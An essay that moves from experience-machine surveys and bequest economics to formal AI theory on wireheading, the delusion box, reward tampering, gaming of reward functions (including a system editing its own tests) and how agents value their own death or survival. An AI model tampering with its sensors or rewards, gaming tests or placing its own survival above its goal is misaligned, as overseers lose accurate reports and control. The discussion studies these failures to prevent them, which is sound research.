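Basil Smith (2011) pointed out that a person who stays where she is may be holding on to her relationships, and that this need not be irrational. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this with American online workers. He offered them a permanent place in a machine where life would be "vastly more enjoyable" but where they would meet only simulated people. Of 140 participants, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them, and 68% of this group said they should accept.

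Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. This fits the idea that people want contact with their actual friends, since the simulated friends were equally convincing in both versions. But a real life without friends or family would also feel worse, so someone who cared only about her feelings would also have a stronger reason to enter in the second version. It is harder to explain the 58% who refused in the first version by saying they cared only about their feelings, since their lives would have felt much better inside.

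To separate reality from pleasure, Rowland changed Boris's story so that he would be equally happy in either life. Boris would die if he didn't choose, so he couldn't leave things as they were. Of 81 online participants, 73 thought he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This matters less than it might seem, because people who saw no difference should have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 said in the written explanation that it made no difference.

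A more serious problem is that reality was free. Write the value of a life as

value = pleasure + w · r

where r is 1 for a real life and 0 for a life in the machine, and w is the weight a person gives to reality. When the pleasure is equal, a person chooses the real life if w is above zero, however small it is. She might choose it even if she thought that pleasure was probably all that mattered but wasn't certain. Rowland's result therefore shows that nearly everyone gave reality some weight, but not how much. In Weijers's version, where the machine was much more enjoyable, the 45% who chose reality must have given it more weight than all the pleasure Boris would lose. Neither study put a number on that pleasure. Both also asked what was best *for Boris*, so w measures the participants' opinions about a good life, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

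Kelly Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every being capable of feeling is attached to a machine that produces constant pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Some may have imagined the pleasure as boring or disgusting, and asking about everyone encourages moral answers. Moral answers are less of a problem here than in a dispute about welfare, because someone who judges a future by moral standards is already considering more than how it would feel to them.

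### Helping without hearing the result

The participants in all of these studies made imaginary choices. In experiments on helping, researchers can give people what they believe is a real chance to help someone, and can control whether they expect to find out what happened.

Psychologists have proposed several selfish motives for helping. Lin and Small (2012) mention two, relieving one's own sadness at seeing someone suffer and enjoying a "warm glow" from helping. Smith, Keating and Stotland (1989) proposed that people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy when things improve. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the opposing view that empathy can make another person's welfare an ultimate goal.

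If people help in order to hear good news, they should help less when they will never hear any. Smith, Keating and Stotland showed students a recorded interview with a student who was struggling at college, and gave them the chance to send her advice. Some expected to see later how she was doing, and others did not. Among the students who reported a lot of empathy, those who expected no news helped less, as the researchers had predicted.

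But people who report a lot of empathy may differ from others in many ways. They may, for instance, be more curious about how things turn out. Daniel Batson and colleagues induced either high or low empathy in participants in three experiments, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, participants could help a young woman in need, and only some expected to hear whether she had improved. Those with high empathy did not help less when they expected to hear nothing.

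In the other two experiments, the researchers told participants that a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, and participants then chose whether to receive an update. If the pleasure of good news has a value of 1 and the displeasure of bad news a value of −1, an update is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average at a 20% chance, 0 at 50% and 0.6 at 80%. Someone who wanted only the pleasure of good news should avoid the update at 20% and become keener on it as the chance rises. People with high empathy did not follow this pattern. Someone who cared about the person in need might want to know either way.

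These results count against one selfish motive, but they don't rule out the others. A helper who expects no news can still enjoy the warm glow of helping, or feel less sad for having tried. Like someone comforted by signing a will, she will get no later news that could contradict her belief that it worked.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship: When One Into One Equals Oneness*, object that a person's sense of self can extend to people close to her, so in helping them she would partly be helping herself. This may show that such help is not selfless, but it doesn't show that the helper cares only about her own experience. Even if a woman regards her sister as part of herself, her sister's pain still happens in her sister's mind, and the woman might never hear of it.

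### Money left at death

People leave large sums to heirs they will not see spend them. This suggests that they care about what happens after their deaths, though the evidence is weaker if some of the money was left over by accident.

Two hypothetical women, both 80, each have $150,000 in savings and spend $10,000 of it a year. The cautious one wants to leave nothing but is afraid of running out, so she plans for the money to last until she is 95. The generous one expects to live to 86 and wants $90,000 to go to her nephew. If both die at 86, each leaves $90,000. Their bank statements would be identical, and the cautious woman's heirs would not know that she had meant to spend it all. She could have avoided leaving this money by buying an annuity, which pays an income for life and then stops, but few people buy one.

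Michael Hurd (1987) looked for evidence that people want to leave money by comparing retired Americans who had children with those who didn't. The parents' savings fell no more slowly, and he concluded that most bequests were probably accidental. The comparison would miss anyone who wants to leave money to a nephew, a church or a conservation trust, and the woman with the wood might well be one of them.

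Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton (2007) dropped the assumption that only parents want to leave money. They used a statistical model in which some people have this desire and others don't, and inferred the share of each from how people spent. They estimated that about three-quarters of elderly single Americans wanted to leave something. They also estimated that about four-fifths of this population's wealth would go to heirs, roughly half of it because of a desire to leave it and the rest by accident. These estimates depend on the model's account of how a person with no such desire would spend.

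Jens Kværner (2023) estimated the desire to leave money from people's finances after severe medical diagnoses. Such a diagnosis would lead the two women, who had behaved the same until then, to spend different amounts. If a doctor tells each of them at 80 that she has three years to live, the cautious woman no longer needs to save for her nineties and can spend $50,000 a year. The generous woman still wants to leave $90,000, so she can spend only $20,000 a year.

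But a diagnosis also changes what people want and need to buy. A woman who is too ill to travel may leave her savings untouched because there is nothing she wants to buy, which would make her look more generous than she is. If she has to pay for nursing, she may look less generous. And even if she keeps $90,000 for her nephew, she may not care how the money affects him.

### Warm glow and what the heirs receive

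The economist James Andreoni (1990) gave the idea of warm glow a mathematical form. He wrote a donor's utility as

U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that a cause receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about her gift only because it adds to G. A donor moved only by warm glow cares about g and would not mind if the rest of G vanished. Andreoni thought that many people care about both.

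The two motives lead to different choices when someone else gives. Suppose the trust needs $100,000 to look after the wood and has $40,000, so the woman plans to leave it the other $60,000. Then a stranger gives the trust $30,000. If she only wants the trust to have what it needs, she can cut her bequest to $30,000 and leave the rest elsewhere. If she only wants to be someone who gave $60,000, the stranger's gift gives her no reason to change her bequest. If she cuts it by less than $30,000, she probably has both motives. Studies of how much people save can't distinguish the two motives, because either would lead people to set money aside.

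In many economic models, a person with a "warm glow" bequest motive gets utility at the moment of death from the amount she leaves. She can't feel a glow then, so if the term refers to a feeling, she must have it earlier, when she signs her will or thinks about it afterwards. If it refers only to a preference for leaving money, it describes something she wants to happen after her death. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which reading is right from how well the model fits people's saving.

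Neither reading requires her to care about what the money achieves. A bequest alone rarely shows whether she does, because a person who leaves $60,000 to a trust usually believes that the trust will get it. The experience machine separates belief from fact, since a person inside it is wrong about nearly everything she values and will never find out. In Rowland's version, both lives were equally happy and Boris would believe he was in reality whichever one he chose, yet nine out of ten people still wanted that belief to be true.

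People may have chosen that answer because they enjoyed giving it and lost nothing by ticking a box, though this is less plausible for those who turned down a much more enjoyable life for themselves. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that most people want at least some things to be true, and not only to believe them. They are little evidence of how much people would give up for this, because nobody has had to choose between a real machine and a real life.

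## What happens when an artificial agent values only what it observes?

An agent that valued only its own observations would enter Nozick's experience machine. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes this comparison, arguing that an agent built to maximise reward would plug in, but one built to care about the state of the world would not. ("Wireheading" refers to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains, and neglected to eat.) A theorist can work out an artificial agent's choice from its utility function, without relying on a survey.

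### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this question for an agent based on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. The agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to every interaction history, and a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment it might be in. Each environment is a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations. When an observation arrives, the agent discards every program that would have returned a different one.

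It then chooses the action with the highest value, using two rules:

V(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o)

V(h) = w · u(h) + the value of the best action after h

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, o is a possible observation and w is the weight the agent gives to utility at that distance in the future. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, assuming the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. No computer could run this agent, because it considers every possible program. It is meant to show what an agent with a given utility function would do if it were not limited by its intelligence.

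Suppose such an agent controls a robot that guards the woman's wood, and observes the wood through a camera. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the camera and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the robot and a program for the box. At first the box passes the camera's pictures on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as taping a photograph of a healthy wood over the lens.

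Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives at each step | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
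| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to weigh the box against the chance that there isn't one. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and let r be its average reward without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if not, so it expects at least P. If it does honest work instead, it gets r if the box exists. Ring and Orseau generously allow it the full reward of 1 if there is no box, so it expects at most P·r + (1 − P). It will certainly use the box when

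P > P·r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. At P = 0.7, for example, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. An agent that averages 0.9 has to be about 91% sure. The threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so an agent that keeps exploring a world with a box can eventually become confident enough to choose it. It may well switch sooner, because if honest work pays 0.5 whether or not there is a box, the box is the better choice once P passes 0.5.

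The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose the goal is to see a hundred new saplings, which would take ten steps to plant but three to fake. Faking is worth at least P × 2⁻³ and planting is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will fake the saplings if P is above 1/128 (about 0.8%).

The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns to predict what its camera will show. Each mistake rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent that starts by giving the true environment a probability of 1/1,024 will make about ten mistakes before it identifies that environment. But if all the environments with a box have a combined probability of 1/8, the agent will learn that it has a box after only about three mistakes. It can then use the box to feed itself a constant picture, which it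 can always predict correctly.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and it learns nothing about the wood from pictures it has programmed itself. It may try the box, but if it used the box constantly, it could not find out which of the many environments with a box it is in.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be sure enough of the box. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an idealised version that can already foresee how its environment will respond. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds the condition that the box can't generate random observations, which would be as surprising as anything in the world.

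Ring and Orseau compare using the box to taking drugs, but the box doesn't impair the reward-seeking agent's thinking. This agent overwrites only its reward and can still watch the wood through the camera. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also overwrite the camera's pictures, so they can no longer see the wood.

The knowledge-seeking agent complicates the idea that agents delude themselves because they value only what they observe. Its utility also depends only on its interaction history, yet it mostly leaves the delusion box alone. The box is attractive when it can supply what the agent values more easily than the world can. However, a knowledge-seeking agent would not be suitable for protecting a forest, because it might cut down the trees to learn how they fall.

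### Scoring histories instead of rewards

Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that a reward-maximising agent will alter its surroundings to get reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted. A robot guarding trees, for example, would protect them only as long as that was the best way to get reward.

Dewey described the observation-utility maximiser, which applies a utility function to its whole interaction history instead of adding up rewards. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* argues that a similar proposal leaves the problem in place, because the function still depends only on what the agent observes, not on what is happening outside the agent.

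This objection overlooks that an interaction history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. The function could therefore give a score of zero to every history in which the agent programs the box. A picture of a standing wood would then get a high score if it came from a reliable camera and zero if the agent had made it. The practical problem is that whoever writes the function would have to think of the box, the photograph taped to the lens and every other trick before a very capable agent did.

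Dewey proposed that the agent learn its utility function. It starts with a pool of possible functions and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. The designers then don't have to write the right function in advance, but the agent has a new kind of evidence that it might tamper with.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a different way to score histories. He noticed that he cared about his dogs when they were out of sight. He couldn't hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He was judging the dogs as his mental model represented them, though he had built that model from observations.

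His agent works in the same way:

1. It explores for a training period and then adopts the program that best explains its history, favouring short programs over long ones. This program is its model, and it can contain hidden variables that the agent never observes.
2. It searches the model for whatever its utility function refers to. The designers might have specified "the number of living trees in this wood", and the agent looks for a variable that fits.
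3. For any history, it uses the model to work out how probable each set of hidden values is, and takes the average utility. This is the same calculation as û(h), with the learned model supplying the probabilities.

If the agent covers its camera, the history records this, and the model predicts that the picture no longer carries information about the trees.

One of Hibbard's two examples uses true-or-false variables, but it is easier to picture with a lamp. Every four seconds, a coin toss sets the lamp to red or green until the next toss. Each second, the agent guesses the lamp's colour one second later and scores 1 if it is right. It can also make its sensor report either colour. During training, it finds that the old colour usually comes back when it stops interfering with the sensor, so something other than the sensor must be storing the colour, and the agent's model represents this as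 a hidden variable.

If the agent watches the lamp, it can predict the next colour with certainty three times out of four and has an even chance of guessing it otherwise. Its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it always has to guess and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the sensor alone.

Changing one word in the utility function makes the agent score 1 when its guess matches the colour it *observes*. The lamp, the sensor and the agent's intelligence stay the same, but the agent can now guess red, make the sensor report red, and score 1 every time.

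In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly. It can infer the variable from two others and be right 99% of the time. If it overrode its sensors, it would be right only half the time, so it again leaves them alone.

Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't get round this by rewriting its utility function to value something easier. The assumptions include that the environment can't access the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges each possible rewrite by its current utility function, so it has the same reason to refuse such a rewrite as the litter robot had to avoid its reward button. Hibbard compares the agent to a man who refuses an addictive drug because he cares about his family and knows that as an addict he would neglect them.

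### The limits of Hibbard's proposal

The designers must specify what the agent should value before it has learned its model. If they write "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent must later find something in its model that counts as John Smith and something that counts as his health. It may find no match, or several. This is the pointers problem again, and Hibbard assumes that designers who know the physical world can write descriptions that work.

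Hibbard's agents also avoid the box only because they need information. In an environment without chance events, an agent with a perfect model can predict everything and gains nothing by continuing to observe. It would then have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it. Hibbard replies that the real universe is not this predictable.

Errors in an agent's model of the world can cause harm even when the agent isn't deluding itself. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. The agent should therefore keep improving its model, but each improvement can change how its utility function applies to the world. Hibbard points out that the agent may try to block such changes, because they could lead it to pursue something other than what it values now.

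As Hibbard says, the two examples are not a general proof. In both, the agent's actions don't affect the lamp or its equivalent, whereas a guard robot can change both the wood and its view of the wood.

### When is there no incentive to self-delude?

Everitt and Hutter give a more general answer for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor. If utility depends only on the inner state, an action's expected utility is

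V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) · u(inner state)

The delusion does not appear in the formula, so the agent can gain nothing from it. Suppose a chess agent has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An honest game has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent spends the game rewiring its sensor to report a win, it will lose, for a utility of −1. An agent that maximised the reported reward would get 0.2 from the honest game and 1 from the rewiring.

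A utility function defined over states of the world can still give an agent a reason to tamper with its sensors, because sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe a function that assigns to each state the reward that the agent's sensor would report in that state. This function favours rewiring the sensor as strongly as any reward signal does. To avoid this, the utility function must ignore what has happened to the sensor. If tampering with the sensor can change the utility of a state by only a small amount, the incentive to tamper is no larger than that amount.

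A learning agent of the kind Dewey proposed can fail even if every utility function it considers meets this requirement. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess agent that thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designer wants it to win and a one-third chance that its designer wants it to lose. It can play safe for a result worth 0 whichever the designer wants, or it can lose on purpose and make its sensor report a reward of 1. Without tampering, a reward of 1 after a loss would prove that the designer wanted it to lose. The agent therefore expects to become certain that losing is good, counts the loss as worth 1, and loses on purpose.

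Their solution restricts what the agent may do. For each action, the agent compares the reward it predicts it will observe with the reward it predicts it would observe if the signal honestly reflected the designer's wishes. After the rigged loss, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but based on its beliefs about the designer, an honest reward has only a one-third chance of being 1. The predictions differ, so the agent may not take that action. It may take an honest loss, but the expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers to play safe.

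The agent can still learn under this restriction. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, the ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate. The proof shows that the restricted agent has no motive to distort its sensor, but does not rule out every action that would do so. It also requires the designers to give the agent beliefs about rewards and utilities that agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter left sequences of actions for later work.

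### Tampering, gaming and trained systems

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the delusion box, which corrupts the information a reward function receives, from tampering with the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable agent could change its score from inside the game. Preventing one kind of tampering does not automatically prevent the other, since an agent whose camera is accurate may still rewrite the program that turns pictures into rewards.

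They also distinguish tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without interfering with it. Ring and Orseau point out that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles may learn to drive in circles. The robot gets its reward without tampering, but its designers wanted it to explore.

The agents in these arguments maximise reward or utility by definition. As Turner argued, a system trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else, so a high score without the intended result is ambiguous evidence about its aims. Suppose a programming system edits the tests that its code was supposed to pass. It may be pursuing the score, or it may have learned to make tests pass without representing any score. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by letting it choose between passing tests that don't count towards its score and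 getting a high score while the tests still fail. Adding a third option, working code that fails a faulty test, would show whether it values either the score or passing tests more than working code.

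## How does expected utility theory treat the agent's own death?

Expected utility theory has no special rule for death. An agent ranks lotteries over outcomes, including outcomes in which it dies. How hard it tries to stay alive depends on the utilities it assigns to those outcomes. If its utility function adds up rewards, its designer may have set those utilities without noticing.

This can happen with AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau adapted for their delusion box. AIXI maximises its expected sum of rewards, giving less weight to later ones. It predicts its next percept (an observation and a reward) by averaging the predictions of every program that might be its environment, giving more weight to shorter programs.

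### Death as missing probability

Some of these programs stop producing percepts. One might return ten and then run forever without returning another. No general procedure can pick out such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them in its average, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If the only possible percepts are a picture of a standing wood and a picture of a felled one, and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 doesn't belong to any percept.

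In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In this theory, an agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. They use "death" to mean only that the next percept never comes, so the agent can never act again.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" considers an agent whose probabilities for what it observes next can sum to less than 1, and it treats the missing probability as the chance of death. The paper proves that this agent behaves exactly as if death moved it into a state where it received a reward of 0 at every step forever. The missing probability has no reward attached, so it adds nothing to the agent's expected total, just as a reward of 0 would. Death therefore has a value of 0 for the agent, although nobody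 specified that value.

Whether 0 is a good or bad result depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as another action has a value above 0. If its rewards are all negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because 0 is then the best it can get.

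They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of growing more powerful. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

### Moving every reward by the same amount

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how rewards affect an agent's willingness to risk death. At each step, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so the same reward counts half as much one step later.

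If the agent always plays safe, its expected total is

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

If it always takes the risk, its chance of surviving to collect the reward at step t is also 2⁻ᵗ, so its expected total is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The agent therefore chooses the safe action. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one gives −1. The risky action's expected value is now −1/3, which is higher than −2, so the agent takes the risk, although the difference between the two rewards is still exactly 1.

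The order switches once the designer subtracts more than 0.5, even if both rewards are still positive. For example, with a safe reward of 0.25 and a risky reward of 1.25, playing safe is worth 0.25 and taking the risk is worth about 0.42.

This is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to a utility function leaves preferences unchanged. That rule is about adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome, and the outcomes here are whole histories. If the designer subtracts 3 from the reward at each step, a long history loses more utility than a short one, because an agent that lives forever keeps losing 3 at every step after another agent would have died.

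A designer can avoid the reversal by including an explicit death state and changing its reward along with the others. The death state then gives a reward of −3 at every step. On average, two-thirds of the total weight falls after the risky agent's death, so taking the risk is worth −1/3 + 2/3 × (−3) = −7/3. Playing safe is worth −2 and is again the better choice, by the original margin of 1/3.

### The utility of a history that stops

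AIXI only adds up rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter extend it to other utility functions. Their extension assigns a utility to every possible history, including those that stop after a few steps. The probabilities of stopping at each point and of never stopping add up to 1, so the agent can calculate an ordinary expected utility that treats its own death like any other feature of an outcome.

The usual rule scores a stopped history by the rewards the agent had collected by the time it stopped, but a designer could choose another rule. If a robot plants saplings and then breaks down, the designer could score its history by the number it planted, or by the number likely to survive the next century. The second score would give the robot a reason to plant well even on its last day.

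Wyeth and Hutter restrict the utility function, because some functions leave the agent with no best plan. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step. To rule out such cases, they require that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. A history that stops after very many steps must then have nearly the same utility as one that starts the same way and never stops. This excludes a function that gives 1 for living forever and 0 for dying, however late.

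They also doubt that missing probability has to mean death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. They explore a pessimistic way to handle this ignorance, in which the agent assumes the worst of the futures its probabilities leave open.

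In their example, the worst future is one where the agent survives and gets the lowest available reward, 1, at every later step. Taking the risk is then worth 2/3 from the predicted rewards and 2/3 from the worst case, or 4/3 in total. The agent takes the risk, and still does after the designer subtracts 3 from each reward.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) mentions that missing probability could also mean the end of the world, and describes a definition of value that counts only histories in which the agent lives forever. An agent that always took the risk would have no chance of living forever, so taking the risk has value 0 under this definition.

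| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Death, with a reward that changes with the others | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Only endless histories count | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

If the lowest possible reward is 0, death and the worst case have the same value, so the usual rule and the pessimistic one agree. This holds for the rewards between 0 and 1 that theorists normally use with AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that the pessimistic version is easier to approximate with a computer for a wide class of utility functions, but admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

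### What an agent learns by surviving

Another difficulty for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it can never observe its own death. Suppose a robot has to cross a frozen lake every day. It starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely, that the ice is completely safe and that each crossing has a 50% chance of destroying it. Each time it gets across, the odds in favour of safety double. After five crossings they are 32 to 1, so the robot is about 97% sure that the ice is safe.

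If the ice is dangerous, only one robot in 32 gets this far, but each robot that does is 97% sure the ice is safe. Its arithmetic is correct, because surviving is evidence of safety. But the robot can't learn from the one event that would prove the ice dangerous, because that event would destroy it. Someone watching 32 robots from the shore would soon see some of them destroyed and learn that the ice is dangerous.

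Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. However dangerous its environment, an AIXI agent that keeps surviving becomes increasingly confident that its next action won't kill it. It doesn't learn that it is unable to die, and it can still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has never jumped off a cliff, for example, it learns nothing from its survival about whether jumping would be fatal.

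AIXI also can't model itself as part of its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. But if such an agent's utility were still the sum of its rewards, it would have no reason to care what happened after the last reward.

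### A stamp collector's last order

The stamp-collecting robot can have such a reason. Suppose its battery is almost flat. It can use the remaining power to order 100 stamps, which will arrive after it has shut down permanently. Or it can recharge and survive, but end up with only 60 stamps.

If the robot's utility is the number of stamps in its collection at the end, placing the order is worth 100 and recharging is worth 60, so it places the order. A robot that instead added up a reward of 1 for each stamp it saw arrive would get 0 from the order and 60 from recharging, so it would recharge. Subtracting 3 from the utility of each outcome changes the first robot's scores to 97 and 57, so it still places the order.

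The stamp collector's death is bad for the collection only because it ends the robot's influence over it, so the robot still has a reason to stay alive whenever it could do something useful later. Suppose recharging would also give it a chance q of finding another 80 stamps. Recharging would then be worth 60 + 80q, which is more than 100 if q is above one-half.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a formal definition of this attitude. Let s and s′ be two states of the world that are the same except that the agent is running in s and not in s′. U is the agent's utility function, and G measures how far it has achieved its goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

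U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

If both states have the same number of stamps, the right-hand side is 0, so the robot must be indifferent between them. Under this definition, the robot also can't presume that survival is better if it can't work out how its survival would affect the goal. A trained neural network usually has no explicit utility function, so the definition doesn't apply directly to most current AI systems.

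A robot that valued its own survival as much as 50 stamps would fail this test. It would value recharging at 60 + 50 = 110, so it would give up 40 stamps to stay alive. Both robots can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so decision theory neither requires an agent to want to survive nor forbids it.

### Buying life insurance

People who buy life insurance make a choice similar to that of the robot that orders the stamps. They give up money now for a payment that comes only if they die. According to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, people in most earlier economic models of saving died at a fixed and known time, so they had no reason to insure. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, made the length of life uncertain and let people value the money they leave behind as well as the money they spend.

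A one-year example shows how this works. Suppose the woman with the wood has savings of 100, in thousands of dollars, and a 1% chance of dying this year. If she dies, the money will pay for the upkeep of the wood. An insurer offers cover at a fair price, which means that the premium equals the average payout, so cover of C costs 0.01C. She has 100 − 0.01C if she lives and leaves 100 + 0.99C if she dies. Suppose also that her utility for money is its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less the more she already has, and that she gives money after her death three times the weight of money during her life. Her expected utility is

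0.99 × ln(100 − 0.01C) + 0.01 × 3 × ln(100 + 0.99C)

She should buy cover until moving another dollar from one case to the other would gain her nothing. At a fair price, this happens when the amount she leaves is three times the amount she would have if she lived:

100 + 0.99C = 3 × (100 − 0.01C)

This gives C = 200/1.02, or about 196. She pays a premium of about 1.96, which leaves 98 for her if she lives and 294 for the wood if she dies. The table gives her best choice for other weights.

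| Weight on money after death | Cover | Money if she lives | Money if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 196 | 98 | 294 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | −50 | 100.5 | 50 |
| 0 | −101 | 101 | 0 |

At a weight of 1 or below, she buys no life insurance. Below 1, she would like negative cover, which, like an annuity, pays her a small amount if she lives and takes part of her estate if she dies. At a weight of 0, she signs away the whole estate. This fits what *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality Probabilities* (Reichling and Smetters, 2013) describes as the conventional wisdom since Yaari, that households with no wish to leave money should put all their investments into annuities.

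The weight measures how much an extra dollar matters after death, not how bad it is to die. With savings of 100, the woman's utility is about 4.6 if she lives and 13.8 if she dies, so these numbers imply that she would prefer to die. Leaving insurance aside, she would pay about 8.5 to raise her chance of dying from 1% to 2%. This is the same kind of mistake as giving AIXI negative rewards.

Subtracting 50 from her utility in the event of death corrects it. She would then demand about 48 to accept the extra risk, but she would still buy the same insurance. The insurance doesn't affect her chance of dying, so subtracting 50 lowers the expected utility of every policy by 0.5. Economists can therefore leave the value of being alive out of models that cover only insurance and annuities, but not out of models of dangerous jobs.

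A life insurance policy also doesn't prove that the insured person cares about what happens after they die. *Dependents and the Demand for Life Insurance* (1989) extends Yaari's model so that the demand for insurance comes from the dependents, whose income depends on how long the breadwinner lives. A husband might take out a policy mainly to avoid conflict with his wife, who insists on it.

### When choices do not reveal beliefs

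Even if the woman buys the policy for her own reasons, the insurer can't tell from her purchase how likely she thinks she is to die. Cover of 196 is the best choice if she gives money after death a weight of 3 and thinks she has a 1% chance of dying. But it is also the best choice if she gives it a weight of 1 and thinks her chance of dying is 1/34, or about 2.9%. Offering her policies at other prices wouldn't help, because the ratio between the two parts of her expected utility is the same in both cases:

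(0.01 × 3) / 0.99 = (1/34 × 1) / (33/34) = 1/33

Her choices reveal only this ratio, which combines her belief with her weight. Economists call her utility state-dependent if a given sum of money is worth more to her in some states of the world than in others.

The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage in a 1971 letter, which Jacques Drèze published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, as developed in Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets on the result.

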